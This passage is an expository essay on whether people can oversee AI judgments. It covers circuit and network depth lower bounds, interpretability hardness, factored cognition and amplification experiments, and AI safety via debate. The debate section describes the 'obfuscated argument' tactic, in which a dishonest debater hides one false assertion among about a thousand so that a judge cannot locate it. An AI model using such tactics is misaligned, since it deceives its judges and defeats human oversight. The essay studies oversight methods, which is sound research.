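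The post also explains why this may not help. Suppose an AI reaches its answer in a million steps and the human version needs the square of that number. At one step per second, the human version would take about 32,000 years, or 32 billion years if it needed the cube. In the post's own example, a language model has learned quick heuristics from its training data, while the human version needs about as many steps as the data set has entries. The post presents debate as a possible way to avoid going through the long version in full.

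The thesis also guarantees only that there are steps a person could carry out, and the chess network's multiplications already meet that condition. An overseer needs steps that a person could judge true or false from knowledge of chess, which the thesis does not guarantee.

### Parity of 30 bits

An overseer might prefer to *flatten* the network, replacing its many layers with a list of separate rules such as "if these inputs have these values, the answer is yes". People could then check each rule without following a long chain of intermediate results. But flattening can make a short computation exponentially longer.

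The standard example is *parity*, the question of whether an odd number of bits are 1. Gates that output 1 when their two input bits differ can compute parity by combining the bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on until one bit remains. For 30 bits, this tree has 29 gates in five levels.

A flat list for three bits a, b and c has four terms: only a is 1, only b is 1, only c is 1, or all three are. For 30 bits the list has 2²⁹ terms, or 536,870,912. *PARITY ∉ AC0* (Shafer, 2018) proves that no shorter list exists. If a term left out one of the bits, an input that satisfied the term would still satisfy it after that bit was flipped. The list would answer yes both times, but the flip changes the parity, so one of the answers would be wrong. Every term must therefore specify all 30 bits, so it covers only one input, and half of the 2³⁰ possible inputs need a term.

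Other formats give very different sizes for the same function:

| Format | Size for 30 bits |
|---|---|
| Tree of two-input gates | 29 gates |
| One layer of neural units and a weighted sum | 30 units |
| Flow chart whose branches can rejoin | 59 questions |
| Three levels of AND and OR gates | 225 gates |
| Two-level list of cases | 536,870,912 terms |
| Decision tree whose branches never rejoin | 1,073,741,824 endings |

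The flow chart checks one bit at a time and tracks only whether the count so far is odd or even. A decision tree checks the same bits but has a separate branch for every sequence of values.

Eldan and Shamir (2015), in *The Power of Depth for Feedforward Neural Networks*, point out that a single layer of neural units is enough to tell whether the number of 1s in the input is odd. The first unit switches on if at least one bit is 1, the second if at least two are, and so on. The output alternately adds and subtracts the units, starting by adding the first. With three 1s it gives 1 − 1 + 1 = 1, which means the number is odd.

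The exponential size therefore comes from the list format, and an explicit rule doesn't have to be that large. One such rule, simple enough for a child to follow, is to count the 1s and check whether the total is odd.

### Håstad's theorem

One extra level of gates shrinks the parity circuit from more than 500 million gates to 225. The 30 bits form six groups of five, and 32 gates for each group test whether its count is odd or even. Another 32 gates cover the ways in which an odd number of groups can be odd, and a last gate combines them. Håstad, in *Almost Optimal Lower Bounds for Small Depth Circuits*, proved how far extra levels can help as the number of bits grows. For any fixed number of levels k ≥ 2 and a large enough number of bits n, no circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with k levels computes parity with

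2^(c × n^(1/(k−1))) gates, where c = (1/10)^(k/(k−1)).

With three levels, the formula gives about 3 billion gates for a million bits but only about one gate for 30 bits, so it provides no useful bound at the smaller size. At any fixed depth, the required number of gates grows faster than any polynomial in n. A polynomial-size circuit for parity therefore needs more levels as n increases, roughly log n ÷ log log n.

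The proof removes one level at a time:

1. Choose most of the inputs at random and fix them at random values. The circuit must still compute parity, or its opposite, on the inputs that remain.
2. Look at the two lowest levels, which might be an OR of small ANDs. Håstad's *switching lemma* shows that after the random fixing, an AND of small ORs can almost certainly replace them. If each AND had at most w inputs and one input in 20w stays free, the chance of needing an OR with more than t inputs is below 2⁻ᵗ.
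3. The new ANDs now sit directly below another level of ANDs. The two levels merge, so the circuit loses a level.
4. Repeat until two levels remain. Every term must now mention every remaining input, as in Shafer's argument, but the terms are too small to do so unless the original circuit was very large.

For *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean*, Wesonga (2026) directed AI coding agents to write a full proof of a lower bound with the same exponent, 1/(k−1). The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

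Accepting some errors would save a great deal of computation in Othello and medical diagnosis, but almost none for parity. *An average-case depth hierarchy theorem for Boolean circuits* (2015) cites the earlier result that circuits of fixed depth and less than exponential size agree with parity on barely more than half of all inputs, hardly better than guessing.

### Folding a line

Håstad's theorem does not apply to neural networks, because their units can do more than AND and OR gates, as the 30-unit parity network shows. Other functions separate deep networks from shallow ones. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) uses a function that folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half. It sends x to 2x up to the midpoint and to 2 − 2x after it, so its graph is a triangle. Two *ReLU* units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero, can compute it.

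Applying the fold to its own output gives two triangles, and each further fold doubles the number, so ten folds give 512. A network with ten layers of two units each can therefore produce a line with 1,024 straight pieces. In a network with a single layer of ReLU units, each unit adds at most one corner, so the same line needs at least 1,023 units.

Telgarsky's theorem also covers approximate copies. For every whole number k ≥ 1 and any number of inputs, there is a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can closely approximate. Their outputs differ by at least 1/64 on average over inputs between 0 and 1.

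| k | Deep network | Shallow networks that fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,008 layers, 3,012 units | up to 10 layers and 1,024 units |
| 13 | 4,402 layers, 6,603 units | up to 13 layers and 8,192 units |
| 30 | 54,008 layers, 81,012 units | up to 30 layers and 1.1 billion units |

The theorem requires the shallow network to have more units than the deep one only once k reaches 13. At that point the deep network has 4,402 layers, compared with 16 in the chess network. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a version in which the deep network needs only about k² layers, but the two networks still differ greatly in depth.

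The same theorem gives a much stronger limit for decision trees, which people often suggest as a readable replacement for a network. Even a weighted sum of many trees fails if the trees together have at most 2^(k³) nodes. At k = 3, the deep network has 62 layers and 93 units, while the trees need more than 134 million nodes.

### One extra layer

Eldan and Shamir found an exponential gap between networks that differ by only one layer. They count the output as a layer, so a two-layer network has one layer of units and then a weighted sum. Their theorem holds for almost every kind of unit in use. For every large enough number of inputs d, there is a function g and a probability distribution over inputs such that:

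- a three-layer network whose width is proportional to d^4.75 computes g, whose values lie between −2 and 2
- every two-layer network of width at most c × e^(cd) has a mean squared error of at least c, where c is a fixed positive constant

The function g depends almost entirely on the input's distance from the origin. A three-layer network can approximate it easily, because the first layer can square each coordinate and the next can work on the sum. In a two-layer network, each unit responds to the input along only one direction. Distance involves all directions equally, and the number of units needed to cover them grows exponentially with the dimension.

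Safran (2026) proved in *Every Layer Counts* that removing one layer from a network can require exponentially more width. For each k ≥ 2, a network of depth k + 1 and width of order d⁴ computes a function with values between 0 and 1 that no network of depth k can approximate with mean squared error below 1/24 unless its width exceeds 2ᵈ ÷ (2d(k − 1)). For the previous decade, nobody had been able to prove an exponential gap between two fixed depths when the shallower network had at least three layers.

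All the inputs in Safran's construction lie exponentially far from the origin. Rescaling them to a normal range would make the function change exponentially fast instead. Safran explains that proving a similar theorem for deeper networks without any such exponential scale would also settle long-standing open problems about circuits. He also cites a result by Hsu and colleagues that a two-layer network of polynomial width can approximate a function to any fixed accuracy if the inputs are spread evenly over a cube and the function changes at a limited rate. The known exponential gaps therefore require unusual inputs, very steep functions or high precision, and a network trained on ordinary data may involve none of these.

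### Whether training produces such functions

Developers train networks by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz (2019) asked in *Is Deeper Better only when Shallow is Good?* whether gradient descent can find functions that need depth. They used fractals, which are shapes made of smaller copies of themselves. A deep network can recognise a fractal with few units because each block of layers folds the copies on top of each other. A shallow network needs exponentially many units to classify every point correctly.

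A shallow network does well if most of the training examples can be classified by the coarse outline of the shape. If classification depends on the finest details, a shallow network fails, and gradient descent is likely to fail on the deep network too. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured that, in general, gradient descent on a deep network learns only what a shallow network can approximate.

In *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) proved part of the conjecture. Under some technical conditions, gradient descent can learn a function only if some three-layer network approximates it at least slightly better than a trivial guess. Gradient descent therefore cannot learn Telgarsky's folded function, even in a network deep enough to represent it exactly. They also showed that no efficient learner that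 relies on averages over the data instead of individual examples can learn parity.

This gives flattening only limited support, because doing slightly better than a trivial guess is far from matching the deep network, and the theorem allows the three-layer network's width to grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Gradient descent can also learn some functions that a shallower network of reasonable size cannot closely approximate. *Optimization-Based Separations for Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of deciding whether a point in d dimensions lies inside a ball. Gradient descent can train a deeper network to do this, but two-layer networks of reasonable size cannot get the error below roughly 1/d⁴. *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2023) finds a similar gap between two and three layers for another group of functions.

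Experiments also suggest that shallow networks can copy deep ones well, though not always perfectly. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2014), Jimmy Ba and Rich Caruana trained shallow networks to reproduce the outputs of deep ones on speech and image recognition. The shallow networks reached accuracies that only deep networks had reached before, in some cases with the same number of parameters as the deep ones. They did better when trained on a deep network's outputs than on the original labels, so depth had helped partly by making training easier.

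In chess, Ruoss and colleagues trained networks with different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters:

| Layers | Chess puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% |
| 4 | 40.5% |
| 8 | 79.5% |
| 16 | 81.3% |
| 32 | 79.5% |

Depth helped up to about eight layers. But the two-layer network solved more than half of the puzzles, and the dip at four layers suggests that the scores also depend on how well training happened to go. None of these networks had exponentially more units, so the experiment doesn't measure how wide a two-layer network would have to be to match the deeper ones.

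A shallow copy would not solve the overseer's problem in any case. A single layer of thousands of units with learned weights has fewer sequential steps, but its numbers are no easier to interpret than the deep network's.

### Finding the inputs behind one decision

An overseer might only need to know which inputs determined one verdict, rather than flatten the whole network. A set of inputs is *sufficient* if the network would give the same verdict whatever values the other inputs took. For example, a bank's network might refuse a loan because of the applicant's income and debts alone. For parity, the only sufficient set is all 30 bits.

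Even checking that a set is sufficient can be hard. A network can represent any logical formula. Suppose it represents a 3-SAT formula and outputs no for some setting of the variables. The empty set is sufficient exactly when the network outputs no for every setting, so checking this is the same as checking that the formula has no solution.

Finding the smallest sufficient set is harder still. The problem is to decide whether there is a small set of inputs that fixes the output for every choice of the other inputs, which places it in Σ₂P, the class from Meyer's theorem. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Pablo Barceló and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks this problem is among the hardest in that class. It is still NP-complete for decision trees, so even when a network converts neatly into a tree, there may be no quick way to find the smallest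 set. The problem is easy for a single weighted sum with a cut-off, because a program can rank the inputs by how much each one contributes.

An overseer can accept a sufficient set of inputs from which none can be removed, even if a smaller set exists. To find one, a program starts with all the inputs and drops them one at a time, putting one back only if the verdict could then change. This takes 79 checks for the 79 symbols of the chess network, but in the worst case a check has to cover every combination of values for the dropped inputs. Trying random combinations is quick but can miss rare exceptions. A sufficient set also doesn't explain why the squares in it mattered.

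### Estimating behaviour from the weights

Rare exceptions matter most when they are catastrophic. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how often a network would do something catastrophic without having to observe it in a test. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a post by one of its researchers, describes methods that start from the weights and don't rely on untested inputs resembling tested ones.

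The post illustrates the difference by asking whether more whole numbers up to 2³⁰ have an even or an odd number of prime factors. A sampling method checks some numbers at random and projects any imbalance onto the rest. ARC's method starts by assuming that the two kinds balance out and that one number's result gives no information about another's. It therefore counts any imbalance among the checked numbers without projecting it onto the rest. If these assumptions are wrong, ARC expects that someone can find the reason and add it to the method.

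ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of a basic type of layered network over random inputs. It describes the inputs by summary statistics, such as their mean and spread, and calculates how each layer changes them. On average over networks with random weights, it needs less computation to reach a given accuracy than running the network on samples. One pass through the layers covers all inputs together, so the algorithm avoids both running the network separately on each input and listing exponentially many cases.

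But trained weights are not random, so the method needs extra information about any structure that training has put into them. ARC hopes to collect this information by watching the network during training, because the finished weights may not reveal it. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. In the worst case, if a network's weights hid an algorithm in this way, analysing them after training would be hopeless. ARC acknowledges in the post that it does not yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it to improve an estimate.

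## Breaking a question into a tree of small human steps

Factored cognition builds a judgment out of small pieces of human reasoning, so that a person can follow and judge each step. An overseer can't get such steps from a network's weights or from a flattened copy of the network. The number of pieces can grow exponentially, but supporters accept this because they don't intend to work through most of them.

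### Workers with fifteen minutes each

In talks in April and May 2018, Andreas Stuhlmüller of Ought described how people could answer a question by breaking it into a tree of small steps. Each question gets its own *workspace*, where one person has perhaps 15 minutes to make progress. This worker can answer the question or ask subquestions, which go to other workers in new workspaces. Each workspace has a budget that the worker divides among the subquestions, which limits the size of the tree. Since nobody stays for long, workers have to write down whatever they want to pass on.

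Some questions, such as why the hero of a novel crashed a car, concern more material than anyone could type or read in 15 minutes. Messages can therefore contain *pointers*, which are references to longer texts or to other messages. A worker can ask about the whole novel by sending a pointer to it, and other workers can each open a small part.

Stuhlmüller notes that workers can carry out any algorithm in this way, for example by following a computer program one instruction at a time. If the system can't solve a problem, it must be because short-lived workers can't come up with the right program.

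### Conditioning, sentences and a textbook problem

One of Stuhlmüller's examples is exact conditioning, the calculation behind the fever table. Workers list every possible outcome with its probability, discard those that contradict the evidence, and rescale the remaining probabilities. With 600 diseases, the list has 2⁶⁰⁰ rows. Stuhlmüller points out that automating 90% of the steps in an exponential tree would not make it feasible. Here, people would still have to process about 4 × 10¹⁷⁹ rows. To make the tree feasible, a model has to replace entire subtrees and learn to do so without an exponential amount of data.

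Another example is judging whether one sentence contradicts another. Anyone who speaks the language can do this, but workers may face a language that none of them knows. They could try to compute a sentence's meaning from the meanings of all possible pairs of its phrases, but Stuhlmüller expects this to take far too much computation. He also thinks finding the right way to split up the task is much harder than judging the sentences.

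The amount of computation depends partly on how often workers repeat earlier work. There are about 1.8 billion ways to build up a 20-word sentence by joining neighbouring phrases two at a time, but the sentence contains only 210 runs of neighbouring words. If workers store the meaning of each run, they have only 1,330 joins to consider. Stuhlmüller proposes such reuse as a first step towards automation, where the system repeats an earlier worker's action whenever the same workspace comes up again. For sentences, reusing a phrase's stored meaning works only if the phrase means the same thing whatever surrounds it.

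Stuhlmüller considers a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook especially difficult. A normal reader would have developed a feel for the subject by solving many easier problems. Workers with 15 minutes each would need something explicit to replace that experience. They might translate the relevant pages into formal statements and then ask whether one implies another, but Stuhlmüller says it isn't entirely clear to him how to do this.

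Stuhlmüller acknowledges the resemblance to early symbolic AI systems such as MYCIN and Cyc. In his view, Ought's main advantage is that it can accept exponentially large computations, because it never plans to run them directly. This addresses only the computation needed for inference. Much of Cyc's difficulty lay in writing down what people know. Stuhlmüller hopes that the workers can set up a process that learns most of this knowledge from data, but he had not shown that they could.

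### How training replaces the tree

In this scheme, the exponential tree defines the answer that the system should give, and alternating amplification with distillation is a way to approximate that answer. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) writes Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model M. *Imitative amplification* means repeatedly training M to imitate Amp(M). With questions that split in two, it works like this:

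1. People answer the simplest questions, and a model learns to imitate them.
2. A person splits a slightly harder question in two, gets both subanswers from the model and combines them.
3. After many such examples, the model learns to give the combined answers directly.
4. The person uses the improved model to answer the subquestions of still harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

Each cycle adds one level to the tree that the model approximates. Suppose training takes 10,000 examples per level. Each example requires three calls, two to the model for subanswers and one to the person, or to a second model that imitates the person.

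| Depth of tree | Questions at the bottom of the full tree | Calls needed to produce the training data |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 300,000 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 600,000 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 1,200,000 |

For a single question at depth 10, running the full tree would take less work than training a model. At depth 40, training takes about a millionth as many calls as the full tree, and the trained model can then answer each new question with one call.

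This saving requires a model that can learn every level. Workers could solve Hex on a board of any size by asking who wins after each possible move, but most theorists doubt that small models could give the right answer every time, as with exact diagnosis. Christiano does not expect amplification to do this, and wrote that he is fine with it failing at tasks that a model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning can't solve either.

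Small errors can also accumulate. Suppose an answer is right only if both subanswers are right, and each round of distillation adds an independent 0.1% chance of error. Accuracy would then be 97% at depth 5, 36% at depth 10 and practically zero at depth 20, unless something corrected the errors along the way.

### Five tasks with known algorithms

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five computing tasks, using a fixed program instead of a person to split up the questions. The last column shows how many times they consulted the program during training.

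| Task | How a question splits | Calls to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Apply a rearrangement of 64 items up to 63 times | Apply it half as many times, then do the same to the result | 7,000 |
| Find the value of one of 64 variables, many defined by two others | Find the values of the two variables in its definition | 6,000 |
| Add up a function over a pattern such as 0??1??, where each ? can be 0 or 1 | Replace the first ? with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |
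| Find the distance between two of 64 points in a network | Find the first step of the path, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Find the label of the group that a point belongs to | Find a point closer to the label and ask about that one | 20,000 |

A second model learned to imitate the program, so the program had to split relatively few questions. The main model started by answering at random. It first learned to answer the questions that needed no help, and those answers then let it learn slightly harder ones. Whenever the model reached 85% accuracy on its training data, the team made the problems larger.

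The model eventually solved all five tasks. Amplification took modestly more training steps than training on the correct answers, and about twice as much computation per question, but it needed only the thousands of example splits in the table instead of tens of millions of correct answers. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) adds that solving the tasks by combining the pieces by hand would take "exponentially much effort".

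The exponential effort here comes mostly from repetition. For example, a pattern of six question marks expands into 64 cases, but there are only 3⁶ = 729 possible patterns, so a program could store the answer to each one. All five tasks also have fast direct algorithms. The experiment therefore shows that a model can find an existing shortcut without seeing correct answers, but not that a shortcut exists for judging a chess position or a photograph. A program did the splitting, so, as Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the results give no information about whether people can break up interesting real-world tasks.

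### Tasks that small steps might never reach

In 2016 Christiano had already described a way amplification could fail, which he called an *obstruction*. An obstruction divides all possible question-answering systems into a weaker and a stronger group, such that amplifying a system in the weaker group never produces one as good as any in the stronger group. A system that starts in the weaker group therefore stays there, however many times the process is repeated.

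His simplest example is a person whose brain holds a random yes-or-no answer for every string of bits. The only way to get an answer is to read the string to the person at one bit per second. If each person works for at most an hour, nobody can get the answer for a string longer than 3,600 bits. Adding workers doesn't help, because the answers for longer strings can't be worked out from the answers for shorter ones.

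A more realistic example is a textbook on general relativity, written by people who have one day each and have never learned calculus. No worker would have time to understand the theory, so many people would have to write correct sentences about it while each understood only a part. Christiano called this a hard problem. On the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment Podcast*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah described a similar test, in which people who don't know differential geometry work for ten minutes each and must together solve the last problem in a textbook on it.

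Even if the workers succeeded, their good intentions might not carry over to the result. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, objected that honest people can carry out a program's steps without knowing what it is for, so they can't prevent it from doing harm. Christiano agreed that a system made of good parts isn't necessarily good, but he hoped to add capability at each stage without introducing harmful goals. He suggested testing their disagreement on simple tasks.

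Another objection is that some learned heuristics have no readable parts. In an online exchange with Christiano, a critic gave the example of predicting a property of a molecule. A network might learn to do this from measurements, but a person who broke the task into steps would need a quantum-mechanical simulation, and would first have to invent quantum mechanics if they didn't know it. The simulation could be much harder for a model to learn than the prediction itself.

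This challenges a condition Christiano had set, that learning all the subtasks must not be much harder than learning the task directly. He replied that the workers don't have to use quantum mechanics and can look for any structure that predicts well, even if nobody understands why it works. He conceded that such cases would need a separate argument that an opaque heuristic is safe. For these tasks, then, amplification does not replace the learned judgment with explicit steps.

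*Intuition*, an essay on factored cognition, discusses Shah's example of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. When people asked how he solved a difficult problem, Ramanujan said he had asked himself what the answer should be, decided it should be a continued fraction, and then asked himself which one. Shah commented that this seems to require "magic flashes of intuition" and doesn't sound very decomposable.

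The essay replies that most steps in all human thinking are hidden, even in simple multiplication, and that people call a result intuitive when they can't explain it afterwards. Each person has a stock of mental operations that work as single steps, and Ramanujan's were unusually powerful. The need for such operations makes the problem worse for factored cognition, because people usually need years of experience to develop new ones, and no short-lived worker has that. A system could start with experts, but their stock of operations would hardly grow.

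The essay's argument applies most directly to trees made only of people. Training can give a distilled model new single-step abilities, although these also come without explanations. Other people can check a mathematician's proof, as they can a chess master's claims, even if the proof was not the source of the mathematician's belief. But many judgments, such as which of two chess positions looks better, have no known short proof.

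### Why split a question and then discard the steps

A reader of Stuhlmüller's talk suspected that the plan was circular. People write out small steps because they don't trust a model trained only on difficult questions and their final answers, but distillation then discards the steps and trains a model on only the questions and answers. If people can answer a question by thinking normally, recording their answers would be much simpler.

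The criticism is fair for questions that one person can answer. But Ought was mainly concerned with work too complicated for any one person to do or evaluate. The only trustworthy answers there may be ones that many people assemble from parts. In that case, the tree is needed to produce the training data.

Christiano and colleagues expect the trained model to solve tasks in its own way, possibly with heuristics that treat a problem as a whole. They consider this flexibility important because solving the parts separately can be much less efficient. The finished model is therefore another learned evaluation. An overseer can check one of its answers with only a few calls to the model, by splitting the question again and comparing the combined subanswers with the original answer. But the subanswers come from the same model, and checking all of them down to the smallest steps would require the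 exponential tree. Christiano wrote that people would probably need some way to reproduce or verify most of the model's implicit reasoning.

### Programmers in relay

Between September and November 2018, Ought tested how well people could work in short turns. In *Solving math problems by relay*, Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans report that 103 programmers volunteered to work on problems from Project Euler, a website of math puzzles that require some code. Each programmer had ten minutes, then passed their notes and code to someone who had never seen the problem.

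The programmers started 40 problems and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, an average of 72 minutes per problem, while Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of the programmers working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes. Goldhaber and Evans warn against drawing a firm conclusion, because they did not rigorously compare the results with those of people working alone and the programmers had little practice. Only 25 of the problems had chains of more than five people.

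The longest chain had 41 people and failed, probably because of an error in a single line of code that nobody found in ten minutes. One participant recalled sometimes spending the entire turn reading a ten-page document. People made the most progress when someone had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which they could do without understanding the whole problem. Splitting a problem usefully therefore requires someone who understands it well enough to define such a step.

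The relay was a chain rather than a tree, and each player could see all the earlier notes. Ought tried tree-shaped splits in 2019, then switched from breaking up tasks to breaking up the evaluation of experts' work. In one experiment, each participant saw one step of an argument about a film review, but not the review or the other steps. Participants could recognise some invalid arguments by their implausible steps, but some bad arguments have no step that stands out.

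### A million moves in the Towers of Hanoi

Recent experiments use language models as the workers, often on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move 20 disks, the player moves the top 19 out of the way, moves the largest, and moves the 19 back on top of it. Each of the two smaller tasks splits in the same way, so the full solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. Distillation could not avoid this exponential amount of work, because the answer itself lists every move.

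*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) divided the puzzle into a series of subproblems for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) divided it as far as possible, asking gpt-4.1-mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model, for one move per call. In each call, the model was given the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and it returned the next move and the new position.

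For each move, the system collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If each answer is right 99.9% of the time, a million single answers will almost certainly include a mistake. Under the voting rule, the chance of a wrong move falls to about one in a billion, so the chance of a perfect run is about 99.9%. The system completed all 1,048,575 moves without an error. Earlier tests had asked leading models for the entire solution at once, and the models usually failed with more than five or six disks.

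This method depends on small steps. The system needs a lead in votes that grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. But if each call has to return many moves, two calls will rarely return identical lists. With 99% accuracy per move, the team's formula puts the total cost more than 10,000 times higher for calls of 1,000 moves than for calls of one move. That cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call, so in this case splitting the task avoids that growth, although the number of moves still doubles with each added disk.

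Voting cannot correct errors that repeat from call to call, just as more search could not correct KataGo's consistent misjudgment of cyclic groups. One move took 18 rounds of voting, even though the task was uniform and simple. Meyerson and colleagues reduced these repeated errors by discarding answers that were too long or badly formatted, since such answers were more often wrong.

Later studies use similar puzzles. *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks* (2025) accepts any legal route to the goal, so an attempt can still succeed after a poor move, though it takes longer. *LEAD* (2026) examines what its title calls the "no-recovery bottleneck". It tests one-move calls on the Towers of Hanoi and on Checkers Jumping, where swapping two rows of n pieces takes only (n + 1)² − 1 moves. Each call receives the current position but no history, so if an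 earlier call made a wrong move that led to a legal position, later calls have no record of the mistake.

Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to find one. Their experiment tested only how well models carry out a plan, because every prompt included the strategy. They leave open whether some important problems have no suitable decomposition, or have one that would take too much computation to discover. In a preliminary test, they had models propose ways to split a problem and vote on the proposals. The results were promising for multiplying large numbers, but schools already teach a standard method for that.

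## Checking one branch of the tree by debate

Debate starts from the same kind of tree as factored cognition, but the judge follows only one branch, as two AIs narrow their dispute to a claim that a person can judge. If both play well, the AI that wins on that claim should also be right about the original question.

### One path instead of the whole tree

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing a holiday. One AI, Alice, suggests Alaska, and the other, Bob, suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears about the beaches or the weather, because each debater raises only the point most likely to win. Similarly, a beginner at Go can't tell whether a program has chosen a good move, but can count the score after two copies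 of the program have played the game to the end.

A counting problem shows how much work this saves. Suppose Alice and Bob are debating how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, which is about 10³⁰. Alice states a total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After 100 rounds, they are disputing a single number. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime.

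To find out which questions debate can settle in theory, Irving and colleagues replace the judge with a program that runs in polynomial time. They assume that the debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computation.

| Statements before the judge decides | What the judge can settle | Class |
|---|---|---|
| None | Questions the judge can answer alone | P |
| One | Is there an x that the judge accepts? | NP |
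| Two | Is there an x that the judge accepts whatever y the opponent gives? | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | The same, with x and y alternating throughout | PSPACE |

The last row describes the contest over a logical formula used in the proof that Go is PSPACE-hard. This contest is PSPACE-complete, so a judge who can only check the finished formula can settle any question in PSPACE by watching two perfect players.

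The judge needs to read only a small part of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a circuit that computes the answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. For a circuit with about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more for its output and two inputs. In general, debates can decide everything in PSPACE, even with polynomial advice, when the judge reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's size.

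### A digit from six pixels

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. Two agents argued over which digit an image showed by revealing single pixels to the judge, a classifier that received no other input.

| Pixels shown | Accuracy without debate | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |

The judge became much more accurate without seeing any more of the image. But the setting was easy for an honest debater, because an agent can't lie about a pixel's brightness and a small image has few pixels to search for useful evidence. The experiment therefore did not test whether an honest debater can find the flaw in a long argument.

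### What the honest debater has to find

Irving and colleagues base their proposal on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and say that whether this holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. In the prime-counting debate, Bob can refute a false total only if he knows which half contains the error. The best method they cite for counting primes below 2¹⁰⁰ takes roughly 2⁵⁰ steps, or about 10¹⁵. The judge has little work to do because Bob has already done a great deal. The theorem allows for this by assuming the debaters have unlimited computation, which no trained model has.

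In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras limit the honest debater's work as well as the judge's. They assume that people can write down a procedure for answering the question, some of whose steps call for human judgment. For example, a researcher might ask whether caffeine helps students learn, and give instructions for finding studies, discarding those with clear flaws and combining the results. The debate has three steps:

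1. Alice writes out every step of the procedure, predicting what a person would say wherever it calls for human judgment.
2. Bob points to one step that Alice got wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

If Alice made a mistake, Bob can find it by running the same procedure and comparing the two records. The honest debater therefore needs only slightly more computation than the procedure itself, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more. The number of human judgments stays constant however long the procedure is. The paper extends the result to people who don't always give the same answer. In that case, Alice predicts the probability of each answer, and Bob can challenge a probability that seems wrong.

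The protocol greatly reduces human work, but Alice still has to write out the entire argument in steps that people can judge. That version may be far longer than the AI's own computation, a possibility that the extended Church–Turing argument does not rule out.

### Obfuscated arguments

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports experiments with people as debaters and judges. The debaters argued about physics problems, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. To qualify, judges had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong.

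At first, dishonest debaters could make ambiguous statements and decide later what they had meant. To counter this, the researchers let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement. If the two explanations differed, the judge could see the inconsistency.

No change to the rules stopped another tactic, the *obfuscated argument*. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim F. The debater picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then asserts both A and that A implies F. Exactly one of the two assertions is false, but neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater can split each assertion again in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, only one of them false, so an opponent who picks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding it.

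The honest debater can say that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument, and the judge can barely tell the two situations apart. Honest arguments in the physics debates were also long and fragile. Two of them had about 30 parts each when less than half of the tree had been written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a final point, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

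They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. An honest debater argues that it is not prime, citing a reliable primality test and offering a proof that the test works. A dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but reliably telling which would amount to being able to factor the number, and nobody knows a feasible way to do that.

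Barnes and Christiano don't expect this particular trick to work, because the honest debater could explain that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. Failing to find a mistake is therefore good evidence for the proof but not for the claims about factors. They found no comparable difference in the physics debates.

If debaters have limited computation, the conclusions a judge can trust shrink from PSPACE to roughly MA, the class of problems where a correct "yes" has a short proof that a program using random numbers can check quickly. A debater could write out such a proof in full, so debate loses the hoped-for advantage of exploring only one branch of an exponentially large tree. Barnes and Christiano would trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a single flaw, or robust enough that it can be wrong only if it contains many flaws.

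### Knowing by reasoning and knowing from data

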